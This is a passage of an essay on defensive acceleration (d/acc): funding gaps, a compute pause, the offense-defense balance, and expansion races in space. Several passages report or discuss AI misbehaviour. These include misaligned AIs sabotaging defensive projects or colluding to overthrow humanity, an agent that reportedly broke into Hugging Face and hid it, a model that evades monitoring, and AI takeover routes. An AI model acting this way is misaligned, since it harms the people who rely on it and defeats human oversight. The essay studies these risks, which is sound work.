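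At about $1.30 to the pound, the commitments in the table come to roughly $1.5 billion. Adding the $155 million that the US government spent on genomic surveillance in 2026 brings the total to nearly $1.7 billion, which is less than the four companies spend in a day. Only about a quarter of the total is money. The rest is tools, training and access to models, which may cost the AI companies much less than the stated value and may leave defenders dependent on those companies.

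The comparison is crude because most data centers have nothing to do with attacking anyone, and defenders use the same AI. The total also leaves out military budgets and what companies spend on protecting themselves. Investors fund defenses too, as Clifford's program at Entrepreneurs First does, but they need customers, and few customers will pay to protect strangers. So there is still a funding gap for defenses that mainly protect people other than the buyer.

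More money may be coming. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, who runs the foundation Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. If a twentieth of that went to defense, it would exceed everything counted above. But the projection depends on Anthropic and OpenAI completing their stock market listings. Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on those companies' valuations. Defense has the same problem, because its largest source of new money would arrive only after AI had become very valuable, and would shrink if the companies' shares fell, even though the models they had already built would still exist.

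### Years of work and little time

Funding cannot get defenses built before offense arrives if the work takes too long, which is the objection Buterin found most compelling. His critics granted that d/acc would be fine if strong AI were 50 years away, but thought it more likely that AI would match humans in general ability within three years and become superintelligent within another three. Buterin thinks superintelligence could take five years or fifty.

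Zaremba compares AI with fire and electricity. Societies took millennia to develop building codes, hydrants and professional fire departments. After Edison's power station began lighting Manhattan in 1882, electricity caused fires and electrocutions, and people needed decades to develop circuit breakers, testing laboratories and a national electrical code. Zaremba thinks societies have only years to develop defenses for AI. Much of the defense against fire and electrical accidents came after the harm, which is acceptable when the harm is a burned city but not when it is human extinction.

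Spending more can shorten the wait. Suppose a set of defenses would take 20 years at $1.7 billion a year, and that doubling the pace requires four times the annual budget. Finishing in five years would then cost about $27 billion a year, which rich countries could easily afford and which is less than 4 percent of what the four technology companies are spending.

Some steps are hard to speed up, even with more money. A trial may have to follow care home residents for three years, and builders can refit only a limited number of schools each summer. Writing proofs about software has sped up far more because AI does most of the work. Extra money is therefore likely to produce cyber defenses sooner than clean air. A funder who expects dangerous AI soon should start the slow projects first and accept weaker evidence for them than a patient funder would.

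### A pause on computing power

Buterin's emergency measure is a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. The simplest version would require owners to register AI hardware and prove where it is. In a more advanced version, a secure chip in industrial AI hardware would check for weekly approvals from three international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties.

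The same approval would work for every device, so the three bodies could not keep one country's machines running while stopping the rest. This is meant to prevent the exemptions that armies usually get. The scheme would not cover consumer laptops. Buterin argues that the switch would do developers little harm until somebody used it, and that it would stay useful as AI methods change, because AI quality has depended heavily on computing power through several generations.

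He also thinks a year of "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacent work. Covid offers some support for this, though the gains were smaller. Vaccines that might ordinarily have taken about ten years arrived in under one, a tenfold gain, while the care home trials of air filters still took years.

Buterin calls the pause and liability "temporary stopgaps". He expects that in about five years a laptop will be able to do what a supercomputer can do today. Better methods would also weaken the pause. If they cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, they would cancel a tenfold reduction in available computing power in about two years and a hundredfold reduction in about four.

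The timing objection applies to the pause as well, because the pause also needs preparation. Chips sold before the rule would lack the lock. If the world's stock of AI hardware doubled every year and nobody retired old machines, unlocked chips would still make up an eighth of it after three years. A 90 percent cut would become possible only in the fourth year, unless governments shut down older data centers directly. And because the lock treats all industrial hardware alike, a pause would gain time for defense but stop some of the best tools for building it, including much of the AI that finds software flaws and designs vaccines.

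### The dispute over AI 2027

In his July 2025 essay, Buterin objected that in *AI 2027* the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everybody else's defenses hardly improve, even though the scenario includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. If the strongest AI could cover fields with factories by 2030, he argued, the second-strongest could put filters, lamps and sensors in buildings. People would also need AI on their own devices, loyal to them, to help them resist a superhuman persuader. If it couldn't reach everyone in time, giving it to politicians, civil servants and key programmers might be enough.

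Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that there might be no second-strongest AI on anyone else's side. He imagines the leading companies absorbing, joining or crushing their rivals in 2028. In the scenario's worse ending, nobody learns to make AI loyal to anyone, so the loyal assistants would not exist. The new medicines would come from misaligned AIs, whose goals are not what their makers intended. Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, added in the discussion that such AIs could produce poor versions of any defense that threatened their plans, or not produce it at all. Even hundreds of AI companies might not help, because they would use similar data and methods.

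The participants also disagreed about how far behind a defender could safely be. Kokotajlo thought a six-month lag was probably too long. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies AI takeovers, thought it would be fine, because large physical projects take years. Much depends on how fast AI improves. A six-month lead makes an AI eight times as capable as its rival if abilities double every two months, but only about 40 percent more capable if they double once a year.

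Davidson suggested that a company could test its AI for sabotage by asking it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and having human experts draw up their own list. If the AI left out a very good idea, that would be some evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo expected the AI to support many impressive projects but not the ones that would stop it, and doubted that people would agree on what the omissions meant. Lukas Finnveden replied that pressure from a whole company's staff would have a substantial effect. Kokotajlo agreed, but said he had been imagining leaders who already trusted the AI. The test is therefore most useful before leaders come to trust the AI.

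Several misaligned AIs might not protect people from one another either. Finnveden thought they could work together to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Davidson answered that one of them could inform on the others for a reward, and that humans have courts and contracts to make their promises believable. Finnveden thought humans probably wouldn't offer enough, even if such an offer would work.

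Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, had not yet read Buterin's essay but objected to the general hope that defensive AI will stay ahead. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. His objection is more about motivation than ability, and public budgets give it some support, since the United States cut its genomic surveillance only a few years after Covid. Software is a partial exception, because Claude fixed hundreds of bugs without a disaster first prompting the work.

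Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that longer timelines leave more room for defense and that building one dominant AI is a dangerous plan. But he challenged Buterin to write his own scenario, running to about 2035, showing who would build each defense and when. The challenge is fair, because the program depends on the order in which technologies arrive. Kokotajlo predicted that writing the scenario would expose problems. For example, perhaps nobody could build the loyal assistants before 2028, when the leading AI might already be undermining the people working on them.

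Events in 2026 have made it harder to assume that defensive AI will be loyal. The Straits Times reports that an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face during a July test and tried to hide what it had done. OpenAI announced its cyber defense program on the same day as GPT-6 Astra, a model that it said can sometimes try to evade human monitoring. Both cases are reasons to spend on defenses that people can check without trusting the AI that helped design them, though neither shows an AI sabotaging a defense. Such defenses include an air filter that anyone can test and a proof that a small program can verify.

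### Projects that help both sides

Funders also have to decide which technologies count as defensive. Nielsen thinks most technologies have both peaceful and harmful uses. He finds it easier to ask whose interest a technology serves, but people who spread misinformation often believe they are helping.

The hawk-dove game shows why the size of each effect matters. When doves keep their prize in 20 percent of attacks and a hawk loses 10 points in a failed attack, hawks make up an eighth of the population. A new tool that raises the doves' chance to 30 percent would, by itself, eliminate hawks. But if the tool also lets hawks attack from a safer distance, so that they lose only 5 points when they fail, about 6 percent of the population remain hawks. If they lose only 2.5 points, hawks rise to about 14 percent, and the tool has done more harm than good even though doves are more likely to keep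 their prize in any single attack.

Quadratic funding is badly suited to this problem because it only counts support. Buterin saw a mild case of this in Gitcoin Grants, a quadratic funding program in the Ethereum community. In its fourth round, some of the highest-earning recipients were Twitter influencers whom part of the community considered harmful. Buterin observes, in a passage Nielsen quotes, that a fully neutral version would fund both sides of a war. He proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, but many people hated the idea. Deep funding has a similar gap when it measures how much one project helped another but not whether it also helped an attacker.

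A funder can avoid much of the difficulty by choosing tools of little use in an attack. Zaremba says the OpenAI Foundation will prioritize defenses that work against any pathogen, including protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. This rule is sensible for biodefense, but it excludes useful work on vaccines for particular diseases.

Another approach is to restrict who can use a tool. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes giving vetted developers and US government partners access to a biology model, under the heading of "defensive acceleration". This may keep the model away from some attackers, but it also lets one company decide who gets access, which conflicts with decentralization.

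The objection doesn't defeat d/acc, because air filters, respirators and proofs about software give attackers little help. It is stronger against current spending, since about three quarters of the $1.7 billion is access to AI tools and help using them, and attackers use similar AI.

### Keeping the program going

Much of d/acc works through approval. Supporters try to build only technologies that meet its standards and admire others who do the same. For this to affect selection over many generations, people would have to keep doing it long after Buterin and his first followers had died. Religions, markets and democracy have lasted that long, but most movements do not. If each generation had an 80 percent chance of passing the norm to the next, the norm would have about a one-in-three chance of surviving five.

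People can also keep the name d/acc while changing what it means. Buterin reports that some people who call themselves d/acc describe their focus as "OFFENSE". Clifford left out decentralization within six months of Buterin's first essay. Nielsen observes that the visions of technology that survive have all had good labels, and that they also tend to attract tribes, which he considers bad for clear thinking.

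Buterin's best reply is that many defensive technologies are worth having for other reasons. His examples include solar panels and cheap medical scanners that could help treat cancer and find the small blood clots some researchers link to long Covid. People will buy these without having heard of d/acc. His reply doesn't apply to most work on rare disasters, which still needs someone to care about it before a disaster happens.

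Laws and technical standards that support that work are likely to last longer than admiration for it. An electrician today installs a circuit breaker because the code requires it, whatever she thinks of the people who first wrote the code in Edison's time. Liability could work similarly if insurers began to require secure equipment. Governments can weaken such rules, but a building code that requires clean air stays in force until somebody repeals it, whereas a budget needs new support every year.

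## Whether a defensive advantage lasts

A building code can require air filters, but someone could still invent a way around them. Castles protected European lords for centuries until gunpowder artillery could break their walls.

Selection is slow, so a short defensive lead has little lasting effect. Suppose the population in the hawk-dove game has settled at one third hawks, because doves keep their prize in only 10 percent of attacks. A new defense raises that to 30 percent. If each point of payoff adds 1 percent to growth per generation, hawks fall to 6 percent of the population after 100 generations. Then attackers catch up, and doves again keep their prize in only 10 percent of attacks. After another 100 generations, hawks are back to 25 percent and still rising toward a third. The lead made doves safer while it lasted, but it changed the long-run population only if hawks died out completely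 and nobody reinvented them.

### A separate balance for every attack

It is hard to tell whether a defensive lead is lasting, because there is no single offense-defense balance to watch. Scholars usually define the balance for a pair of states and a particular territory, as Cullen O'Keefe notes in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*. Suppose an island can protect its main port by spending a third of what its neighbor spends on attacking it. Protecting the whole coast might require matching the neighbor's spending, because the island has to guard every beach where the neighbor could land. The balance is then 3 to 1 in the island's favor at the port but 1 to 1 along the coast, and strengthening the port may only divert the attack to a beach.

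Better defense for one state can make another less safe. A missile shield makes its owner harder to hit, so the threat of retaliation does less to deter the owner from attacking first. A rival may respond by building more missiles or by striking before the shield is finished.

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) point out in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that the same AI system can favor attackers in one area and defenders in another. They think attackers often have the easier job, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. They also list factors that can change very quickly, such as who can use a system and how its developers release it. For example, if a company publishes a model it had reserved for vetted defenders, the defenders could lose their lead in a day.

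An aggressive agent can choose the most profitable attack available, just as a hacker can look for unprotected computers. A funder who improves the average defense may therefore not affect selection at all.

### Six centuries of war deaths

O'Keefe was replying to the writer Maxwell Tabarrok, who argues that the balance rarely changes much even when technology does. Tabarrok's main evidence is a chart of the share of the world's people killed in war each year from 1400 to 2013. The rate mostly swings between about 1 and 100 deaths per 100,000 people, with almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords to tanks and aircraft.

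Tabarrok finds similar stability in computing and biology. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet no country has won a decisive advantage in cyberwar, and viruses and ransomware threaten only a small part of the online economy. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. His tentative explanation is that every attacker is also a defender. Invaders have to hold what they conquer, and hackers have to secure their own computers, so a technology that makes attacks easier also creates problems for the people who use it.

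If Tabarrok is right, fears about AI upsetting the balance are exaggerated, but so are some hopes for d/acc. Whatever restores the balance after a new weapon would presumably restore it after a new defense too. A funder could still gain time, perhaps decades, and save many lives, but could not permanently change which agents prosper.

O'Keefe objects that deaths do not measure the balance between offense and defense, because strong defenses can make a war longer and deadlier, as the trenches did in the First World War. He suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States control about 30 percent of the world's land, and he is 99 percent confident that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago controlled much less than 1 percent. This is some evidence that attackers have done well over the long run. But states also gained land through settlement and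 faster population growth, as farmers did, so the trend does not show how much land they took by force.

The cyber evidence has a different weakness. People put valuable things online because encryption made it reasonably safe. If thieves could read every payment, people would make few payments online, and losses might still be a small share of the total. Part of the benefit of strong defense is that people are willing to build more, and nobody can observe the businesses that would have existed with better or worse defenses.

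O'Keefe's other main reply is that a conquered people gains nothing when its conqueror later has to defend the land. This would hold even if the balance between attack and defense always returned. It is bad for d/acc because attackers with a temporary advantage can eliminate peaceful agents permanently, while defenders with one usually leave some aggressive agents alive to try again. Preventing even one period of easy attack could therefore matter for selection, though a funder would have to know roughly when it was coming.

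He also doubts that an AI would always have to defend itself against its own weapons, which Tabarrok's explanation requires. An AI would be immune to any disease it released, and if it no longer needed human workers, it could also make the air unbreathable without much danger to itself.

Finally, O'Keefe observes that the worst wars have become deadlier. No war on the chart before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000, but several later ones did. A commenter answered that earlier wars could be just as destructive locally. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5 percent of the population but barely affected the world figure, whereas the world wars involved much of the planet at once. O'Keefe called this a good point. The point changes the explanation but is not very reassuring, because a disaster that strikes many places at once may leave nowhere untouched.

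### How defenders adjust

Prices may explain some of the stability. Suppose a $1,000 drone can destroy a $5 million electrical transformer. If a $50,000 cage stops the drone, the transformer's owner will buy one, and the new weapon will cost her $50,000 instead of $5 million. The more valuable the target, the more kinds of protection its owner can afford. Accurate rifles made it much easier to shoot at a president from a distance, and bodyguards responded with armored cars and bulletproof glass.

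People who project the trend in weapons forward and assume that defenders do nothing will therefore overestimate the damage. But the owner is still $50,000 worse off, and a poorer utility might not build the transformer. Aggression can do well even when hardly any attacks succeed, because the threat of attack keeps using up peaceful agents' resources.

Adjustment also takes time. Foxes rarely eat all the rabbits in a large area, because foxes starve when rabbits become scarce and some rabbits find places to hide. In a small enclosure, the foxes can eat every rabbit before their own numbers fall, leaving none to recover. The long record of human recovery has a related weakness as evidence, because nobody would be here to study it if a weapon had ended civilization.

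This is a reason for funders not to pay for defenses that owners will soon buy themselves. Funding the transformer cage would only get it built a year or two sooner. Money has more effect where the damage would be irreversible, or where defenders can't respond quickly enough after seeing the weapon.

### When both sides invest more

The balance between attack and defense does not have to return to where it started. In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that when both sides invest more, the extra investment can help attackers at first and defenders later. Corsi and colleagues build on their work.

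A simple model shows how this could happen with software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders have equally good search tools, so each side independently finds the same share of the flaws. Defenders fix every flaw they find, so attackers can use only the ones that defenders missed.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Average number attackers can use | Chance that attackers can use at least one |
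|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | More than 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 9 | More than 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

Better tools for everyone increase the number of usable flaws until each side finds half of all flaws, and reduce it after that. The surge in flaws that AI found in 2026 could belong to either half of the table. A funder of a tool that both sides will use may therefore do harm at first, and should be prepared to keep funding such tools until defenders find nearly all flaws.

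In this model the advantage can last. The program has a set number of flaws, and repaired flaws stay repaired, so attackers eventually run out of flaws to exploit. But real programs keep changing, and each new version can add flaws. For the advantage to last, defenders would have to find flaws faster than programmers add them, or prove each new version safe before anyone uses it.

### One undefended domain

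Even a lasting defensive advantage in software might not be enough if attackers could win some other way. Buterin thinks strong defenses in some domains can make up for weak ones in others, but his critics think attackers need only one decisive opening to win.

Whether a defensive advantage lasts depends on whether an attacker has to get past all the defenses or only one. Suppose an AI plans to release a virus. It has to break into a laboratory's computers, get a worker to help, avoid early detection and spread the virus through buildings that clean their air. If the defense at each of these four steps independently has a 90 percent chance of stopping the plan, the plan succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. Weakening one defense to 50 percent raises that only to one in 2,000.

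Now suppose there are four separate ways to win, such as disease, cyberattack, drones and mass persuasion, and each would be enough on its own. With the same 90 percent defenses, an AI that tries all four has a 34 percent chance of succeeding. If one defense drops to 50 percent, the AI's chance rises to 64 percent.

Strength in one domain helps in some others. Secure software helps to protect laboratories and drones, but it does little against an attack that avoids computers. Buterin's view is most plausible if no single route leads to a sudden and complete victory, and he argues that small drones and mirror life do not. A critic needs only one route that does. For example, an AI that persuaded somebody to connect it to nuclear weapons might be able to threaten everyone without defeating any other defense.

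Defensive AI could also have gaps because of who controls it. An AI that belongs to a police force or a company has to obey the law, while an escaped AI can use stolen money and hacked servers. The lawful AI has advantages such as public trust and help from governments, but it may not be allowed to act everywhere. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* considers the possibility that friendly AI never settles space, because the institutions in charge don't want it to or have no mandate for it. An AI without those limits could then build up strength there unopposed.

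If the routes are separate, a defensive lead also has a shorter expected life. If attackers have a 10 percent chance per decade of reopening each of four routes, the chance that they reopen at least one is 34 percent per decade. As long as one route is profitable, aggressive agents can specialize in it. A funder who believes the routes are separate should therefore work on the weakest domain first, even if the same money would bring larger improvements elsewhere.

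### When there is nothing left to invent

New inventions could end any of these leads. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill accepts that castles and trenches helped defenders only until somebody found a way past them. But he argues that this risk might end at technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which people have invented all major technologies, because nobody could then surprise a defender with a new kind of weapon.

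A defense could last forever even if progress slowed gradually instead of stopping suddenly. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that somebody invents a way past a defense in the first century. If the chance stays at 10 percent in each later century, the defense has a 35 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and almost no chance of lasting 10,000. If the chance halves every century because less remains to discover, the defense has an 81 percent chance of lasting forever.

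If technology matured and levelled off, that would preserve an advantage whether attackers or defenders held it. People might also mistakenly think technology had matured. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) says in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* that it is unclear whether technology ever levels off.

MacAskill adds that settling space could make defense permanently dominant. If groups can easily hold the star systems they settle, the first division of those systems could last indefinitely, apart from gifts and trades. He suggests this as a possibility and does not discuss how a war in space would work.

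### War between galaxies

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, concluded in November 2025 that defenders would have a large advantage in a war between galaxies. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, retells the argument as a reason to expect a mostly peaceful universe.

Millidge imagines a civilization in the Andromeda galaxy attacking one in the Milky Way, 2.5 million light-years away. Each is technologically mature and uses the energy of an entire galaxy, and nothing travels faster than light. The attackers can use lasers, very fast missiles or invasion ships.

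The lasers would draw power from collectors around the attackers' stars. Wiblin gives a combined power of 10³⁵ watts and says this would destroy the Earth in a few microseconds. Blowing the Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, so at that power it would take about a thousandth of a second. Either way, the defenders would have no time to respond, because the laser's light would be their first warning.

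But the attackers see their targets as they were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam needs another 2.5 million years to arrive. Suppose a space habitat changes its speed by 1 meter per second, slower than a walk, just after the light the attackers see leaves it. Ignoring gravity, when the beam arrives the habitat will be about 1,000 times as far from its expected position as the Earth is from the Sun. Covering everywhere it might be with a beam 300 kilometers wide would take about a billion billion shots. Stars and planets are much easier to hit because they cannot dodge.

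Missiles can correct their course as they get closer, so they can track moving habitats. But they are slower than light. At 90 percent of the speed of light, a missile from Andromeda would arrive almost 280,000 years after the light from its launch. Because space is nearly empty, the defenders only have to push the missile slightly off course and damage its steering, rather than destroy it.

Invasion ships have to carry the fuel to slow down at the end of the journey. Suppose a ship's exhaust leaves at a tenth of the speed of light. To stop from half the speed of light, the ship has to begin braking with 243 tonnes of mass for every tonne that arrives. To stop from 90 percent, it needs almost 2.5 million tonnes. The exhaust would point toward the defenders, who could watch it for thousands of years while using their own factories to prepare for the ship's arrival.

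A careful civilization could make all three attacks harder by spreading out. Millidge suggests that it take its stars apart for hydrogen and live in billions of habitats that change course at random, with hidden factories and spare sensors. Attackers would then use more resources in a war than they could gain from it. Even an agent that wanted only to maximize paperclips would make more of them by staying in its own galaxy.

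That is very close to what the selection argument requires, because it makes aggression unprofitable for agents with almost any values. But there are important exceptions. An attacker might hate its victim enough to accept the loss, and a surprise attack could cripple a civilization that lived around its stars or had only recently settled its galaxy. Humanity is much more exposed than either kind of civilization, since almost everyone lives on one planet with a predictable orbit.

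Spreading out also uses a star's energy less efficiently than building collectors around it, and a mind spread over a large area has to wait for signals to cross it. After a million years of peace, a civilization might be tempted to move back to its stars, like the doves that drop their defense once hawks have gone. It could not count on scattering again in time, because a laser attack would come without warning.

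The argument depends mostly on distance, so it is weaker between neighboring stars. At 10 light-years, the information and the beam together take 20 years to travel. The same habitat would be about 630,000 kilometers from its expected position, and attackers could cover the area with about 18 million shots instead of a billion billion. Millidge thinks defenders keep only a small advantage at this scale. MacAskill's scenario depends on groups holding individual star systems, the case Millidge's argument supports least.

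### Objections from physics and strategy

*SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, an anonymous review, raises nine objections to Millidge's reasoning but still describes his conclusion as probably right. Several of the objections affect his claims about the weapons more than that conclusion.

The most serious technical error concerns the lasers. A beam of light spreads as it travels, so focusing one across the enormous distance between galaxies takes a very wide source. Millidge supposes that a source thousands of kilometers wide could focus a beam on a target a few hundred kilometers across. According to the review, the source would have to be at least 100 billion kilometers wide. But for infrared light, the review's formula gives a width of about 150 million kilometers, roughly the distance from the Earth to the Sun. That is far wider than Millidge allowed for, but it may be possible for a civilization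 that surrounds stars with collectors.

Another objection in the review is that lasers spread across a galaxy could not be coordinated during a battle, because signals between them would take thousands of years. The delay would matter less for a first strike against stars, because attackers could plan it long in advance.

Pushing missiles aside would take more energy than Millidge's word "nudge" suggests. For a billion-kilogram missile, the review estimates about 10²⁰ joules, roughly a quarter of the energy the world now uses in a year. But such a missile carries more than 10²⁶ joules at 90 percent of the speed of light, so the defenders would use about a millionth of the energy that the attackers did. The review assumes that the defenders have about 4,000 seconds to push. Somebody watching from the target would have less than 400, because the missile follows closely behind its own light.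 Even if the shorter time meant that the push took 100 times as much energy, defense would still take far less energy than attack, provided that the defenders noticed the missile.

A harder objection to answer is that Millidge assumes two evenly matched civilizations, while unequal ones are more likely, according to the review. A defensive advantage increases the resources needed for conquest, but a much larger civilization could still have enough. If one side had 1,000 galaxies and the other had one, the larger side could waste most of its resources and still win.

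*Colder Wars* is much more pessimistic, arguing that the threat of retaliation will not keep the peace in space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost certain. This does not directly contradict Millidge, whose mature defenders survive mainly by being hard to hit, because it could accurately describe the period before they mature. A civilization that knows its young neighbor will soon be impossible to attack has a reason to attack now, so the prospect of permanent defense could make the years before it more dangerous.

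People disagree widely about how likely war in space is to favor defense. Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident that it would, and their confidence surprises him. In the discussion of his talk, one commenter put the chance at perhaps 80 percent, because places in space are far apart and take a lot of resources to reach, so whoever arrives first can protect them with a small fraction of their resources. The commenter acknowledged that the most efficient structures might be too slow to dodge attacks, in which case defense would also take a lot of resources. The figure is an informed guess, since nobody has fought such a war. Carlsmith worries about the chance that defense won't have the advantage, because some agents might value growth and weapons for their own sake, and nobody could persuade them to agree to limits.

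The same commenter left out attacks that destroy resources without capturing them. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which empty space falls into a more stable state and destroys everything it reaches. The commenter put the chance that somebody could trigger it at about 40 percent. A greedy agent would gain little by doing so, but a tiny group might be able to end a civilization, however widely it had spread. The only defense might be to stop anyone from starting it, which would require the kind of central control that Buterin wants to avoid.

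Distance offers little protection against information either. *Space settlement and the time of perils* points out that misaligned AI or a harmful ideology could spread between settlements at the speed of light, even if physical attacks were impossible. It quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who expects that if unaligned AI affected one planet, it would probably affect them all. A signal would need no fuel to slow down, and if it took over a computer, it could turn the defenders' lasers against them.

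### What present funding can still change

If distance and the speed of light determine whether attack or defense has the advantage between galaxies, spending on defensive technologies such as air filters cannot change that. Present spending could influence the far future only by changing what happens before then, including whether humans survive and which agents still exist when the defensive advantage becomes permanent.

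Secure software is a partial exception. A proof that a program cannot misuse memory would be as valid in Andromeda as on Earth, so methods people develop now could remain useful at technological maturity. But far more capable AI would probably rediscover them anyway, and a proof about software does not stop people from adopting a harmful ideology.

Forethought's essay also describes how a short lead could become a long one, which MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity. His example is a world government whose leaders can stay in power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and then use the 20 to secure 40. If each step has a 90 percent chance of success, they have a 35 percent chance of completing ten steps, which would keep them in power for more than 10,000 years. If every step lasted only 10 years, they would need more than 1,000 steps to last as long and would almost certainly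 fail.

D/acc could work in the same way if each defense helped people build a longer-lasting one. Secure computers might do this, since engineers could use them to design other defenses without an attacker interfering. A stockpile of respirators might keep the engineers alive, but it would not help them design longer-lasting defenses. A funder who cares mainly about selection would therefore give more weight to security for research and manufacturing than one who cares mainly about the next pandemic.

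But the leaders in MacAskill's example could just as easily be dictators, and defenses that protect a peaceful society from invasion would also protect a cruel one from anyone who tried to rescue its people. MacAskill leaves open whether permanent defense dominance would be good overall.

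## Expansion races that need no aggression

Even a permanent defense protects only what an agent already holds. It does not stop a neighbor from growing faster without attacking anyone.

Suppose two populations start with equal resources, and defense is so good that neither can take anything from the other. One grows by 2.0 percent a year and the other by 2.5 percent. After t years, the slower population's share of the total is

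1 / (1 + (1.025 / 1.02)^t)

| Year | Slower population's size, compared with the start | Faster population's size, compared with the start | Slower population's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 7 times | 12 times | 38% |
| 400 | 2,750 times | 19,500 times | 12% |
| 1,000 | 400 million times | 53 billion times | 0.7% |

By year 400 the slower population is 2,750 times richer than it was and has never lost anything to theft, but it holds only about 12 percent of the total. If a trait such as caring less about leisure helped the faster population grow, that trait now dominates the world without any fighting. Bostrom's hobbyists lose ground to their rivals in the same way.

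Growth like this has to stop when there is nothing left to claim. Suppose the unowned resources run out in year 400. After that, either population could grow only by taking from the other. Perfect defense prevents this, so the slower one keeps its 12 percent. That is much better than losing everything to a rival seven times its size, but defense only preserves the share each population had when the resources ran out. If they had run out in year 100, the slower one would have kept 38 percent.

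A long race can also make a very good but imperfect defense inadequate. Suppose an attacker has to use 100 times as many resources as the defender. The faster population would not have enough in year 400, but after about 940 years it would have more than 100 times the slower one's resources. Aggression could then benefit an expansionist agent that has been peaceful for centuries.

### Burning the cosmic commons

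In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modeled a race of this kind in space. Colonists send out "seeds", ships that can each start a colony at an "oasis" such as a star. The first seed to land at an oasis keeps it. Hanson sets aside differences in how hard oases are to defend, so colonies never lose their homes to invaders, and everything that goes wrong in the model comes from the race to unclaimed oases.

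The colonists at the front of the expansion are, by definition, the ones who advance fastest. Let x be the distance a seed travels and T the time from one landing to the next, including the years a colony spends building new seeds. N is the number of seeds a colony launches, and A is the number it has to launch for one to survive the trip on average. At the front, colonists behave as if they were solving this problem:

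maximize x / T, subject to N / A ≥ 1

Suppose a patient colony builds for 100 years, then launches 1,000 seeds toward stars 10 light-years away. If one seed in 100 survives, the colony founds ten others. A hasty colony launches only 100 seeds after 40 years and, at the same survival rate, founds one. If the trip takes 20 years, patient colonists advance 10 light-years every 120 years and hasty colonists do so every 60. The number of hasty colonies at the front does not grow, but they reach each new star first.

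If colonies at the front had more than one surviving offspring on average, some seeds could leave a little sooner or fly a little farther and pull ahead of the rest. Hanson therefore concludes that at a stable front, only one seed from each oasis survives, on average, to settle another. If only one seed in a trillion survives the trip, a colony uses its resources to make a trillion seeds and gets one new colony.

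Even in this model, if the danger to a seed is the same at every point of its flight, colonists at the front do not leave until growth at home begins to slow, because until then they gain more by building than by leaving. Hanson suggests that colonists with these preferences would stay in our solar system until its economic growth slowed.

He compares the expansion to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. The kindling is whatever supports rapid growth, and the trunks are resources that take too long to exploit, perhaps including most of a star's light. Colonists who fall behind but keep their ancestors' preferences try to catch up with the front instead of settling down and building something lasting.

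The trunks could matter a great deal to slower agents. Hanson notes that later waves of colonists, with different preferences, might use what the first wave left, and he considers leaving out these slower waves perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis. A wave that set out from the same place at the same time, moving at 79 percent of the first wave's speed, would cover about half the volume of space that the first wave did. If defense took few resources, its colonists could keep what they found, so a peaceful agent might lose the race and still do fairly well.

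### How much time selection has

Hanson's result depends on colonists having varied or changeable values, on colonies being free to act on those values, and on the race lasting long enough for the fastest to take over the front. Hanson (2008) argued that which "personalities" prevail depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Policing the front would be hard. Hanson pointed out in a March 1998 email discussion that colonists without property rights would already be moving as fast as they could sustain, so the resources needed to catch anyone who got ahead would grow roughly exponentially with their lead.

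Selection also has a larger effect when expansion takes more generations. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's model, in which colonists make many short hops, with long-range settlement, which takes few generations and limited resources. Suppose one type of colonist leaves 0.1 percent more descendants per generation than another. Its numbers relative to the other type grow by about 1 percent over ten generations and by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 generations.

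MacAskill estimates in an essay for Forethought that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to the galaxies beyond it, would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. If one civilization can launch all its ships from home, selection has very little time to work on their descendants, so the ships would mostly carry the values of whoever launched them.

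Jim Buhler, who writes about the long-term future, has generalized Hanson's idea as the Grabby Values Selection Thesis. Under this thesis, some values favor expansion more than others, so the civilizations and AI systems that expand most will tend to have those values. An agent that wants to spread for its own sake will probably claim more territory than one that worries about polluting space.

Buhler expects this selection within and between civilizations. He thinks it has far more room to operate within a civilization, unless the civilization fixes its values before the most expansionist groups can take over. If civilizations do fix their values that early, selection can still favor one civilization over another but cannot keep changing their values from the inside.

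Buhler regards the thesis as almost trivially true but is much less sure how strong the effect is. The speed of light may limit it, because if even a moderately ambitious civilization can get close to that speed, an obsessive one gains little by trying harder. A reader of his essay raised this objection, and Buhler called it a very good point.

### First claims that last forever

MacAskill thinks star systems may be easy to defend. If they are, a rule of "finders keepers" could let the groups with the most power when settlement begins keep that power indefinitely without conquering anyone. He thinks this could happen surprisingly soon after AI begins improving itself rapidly.

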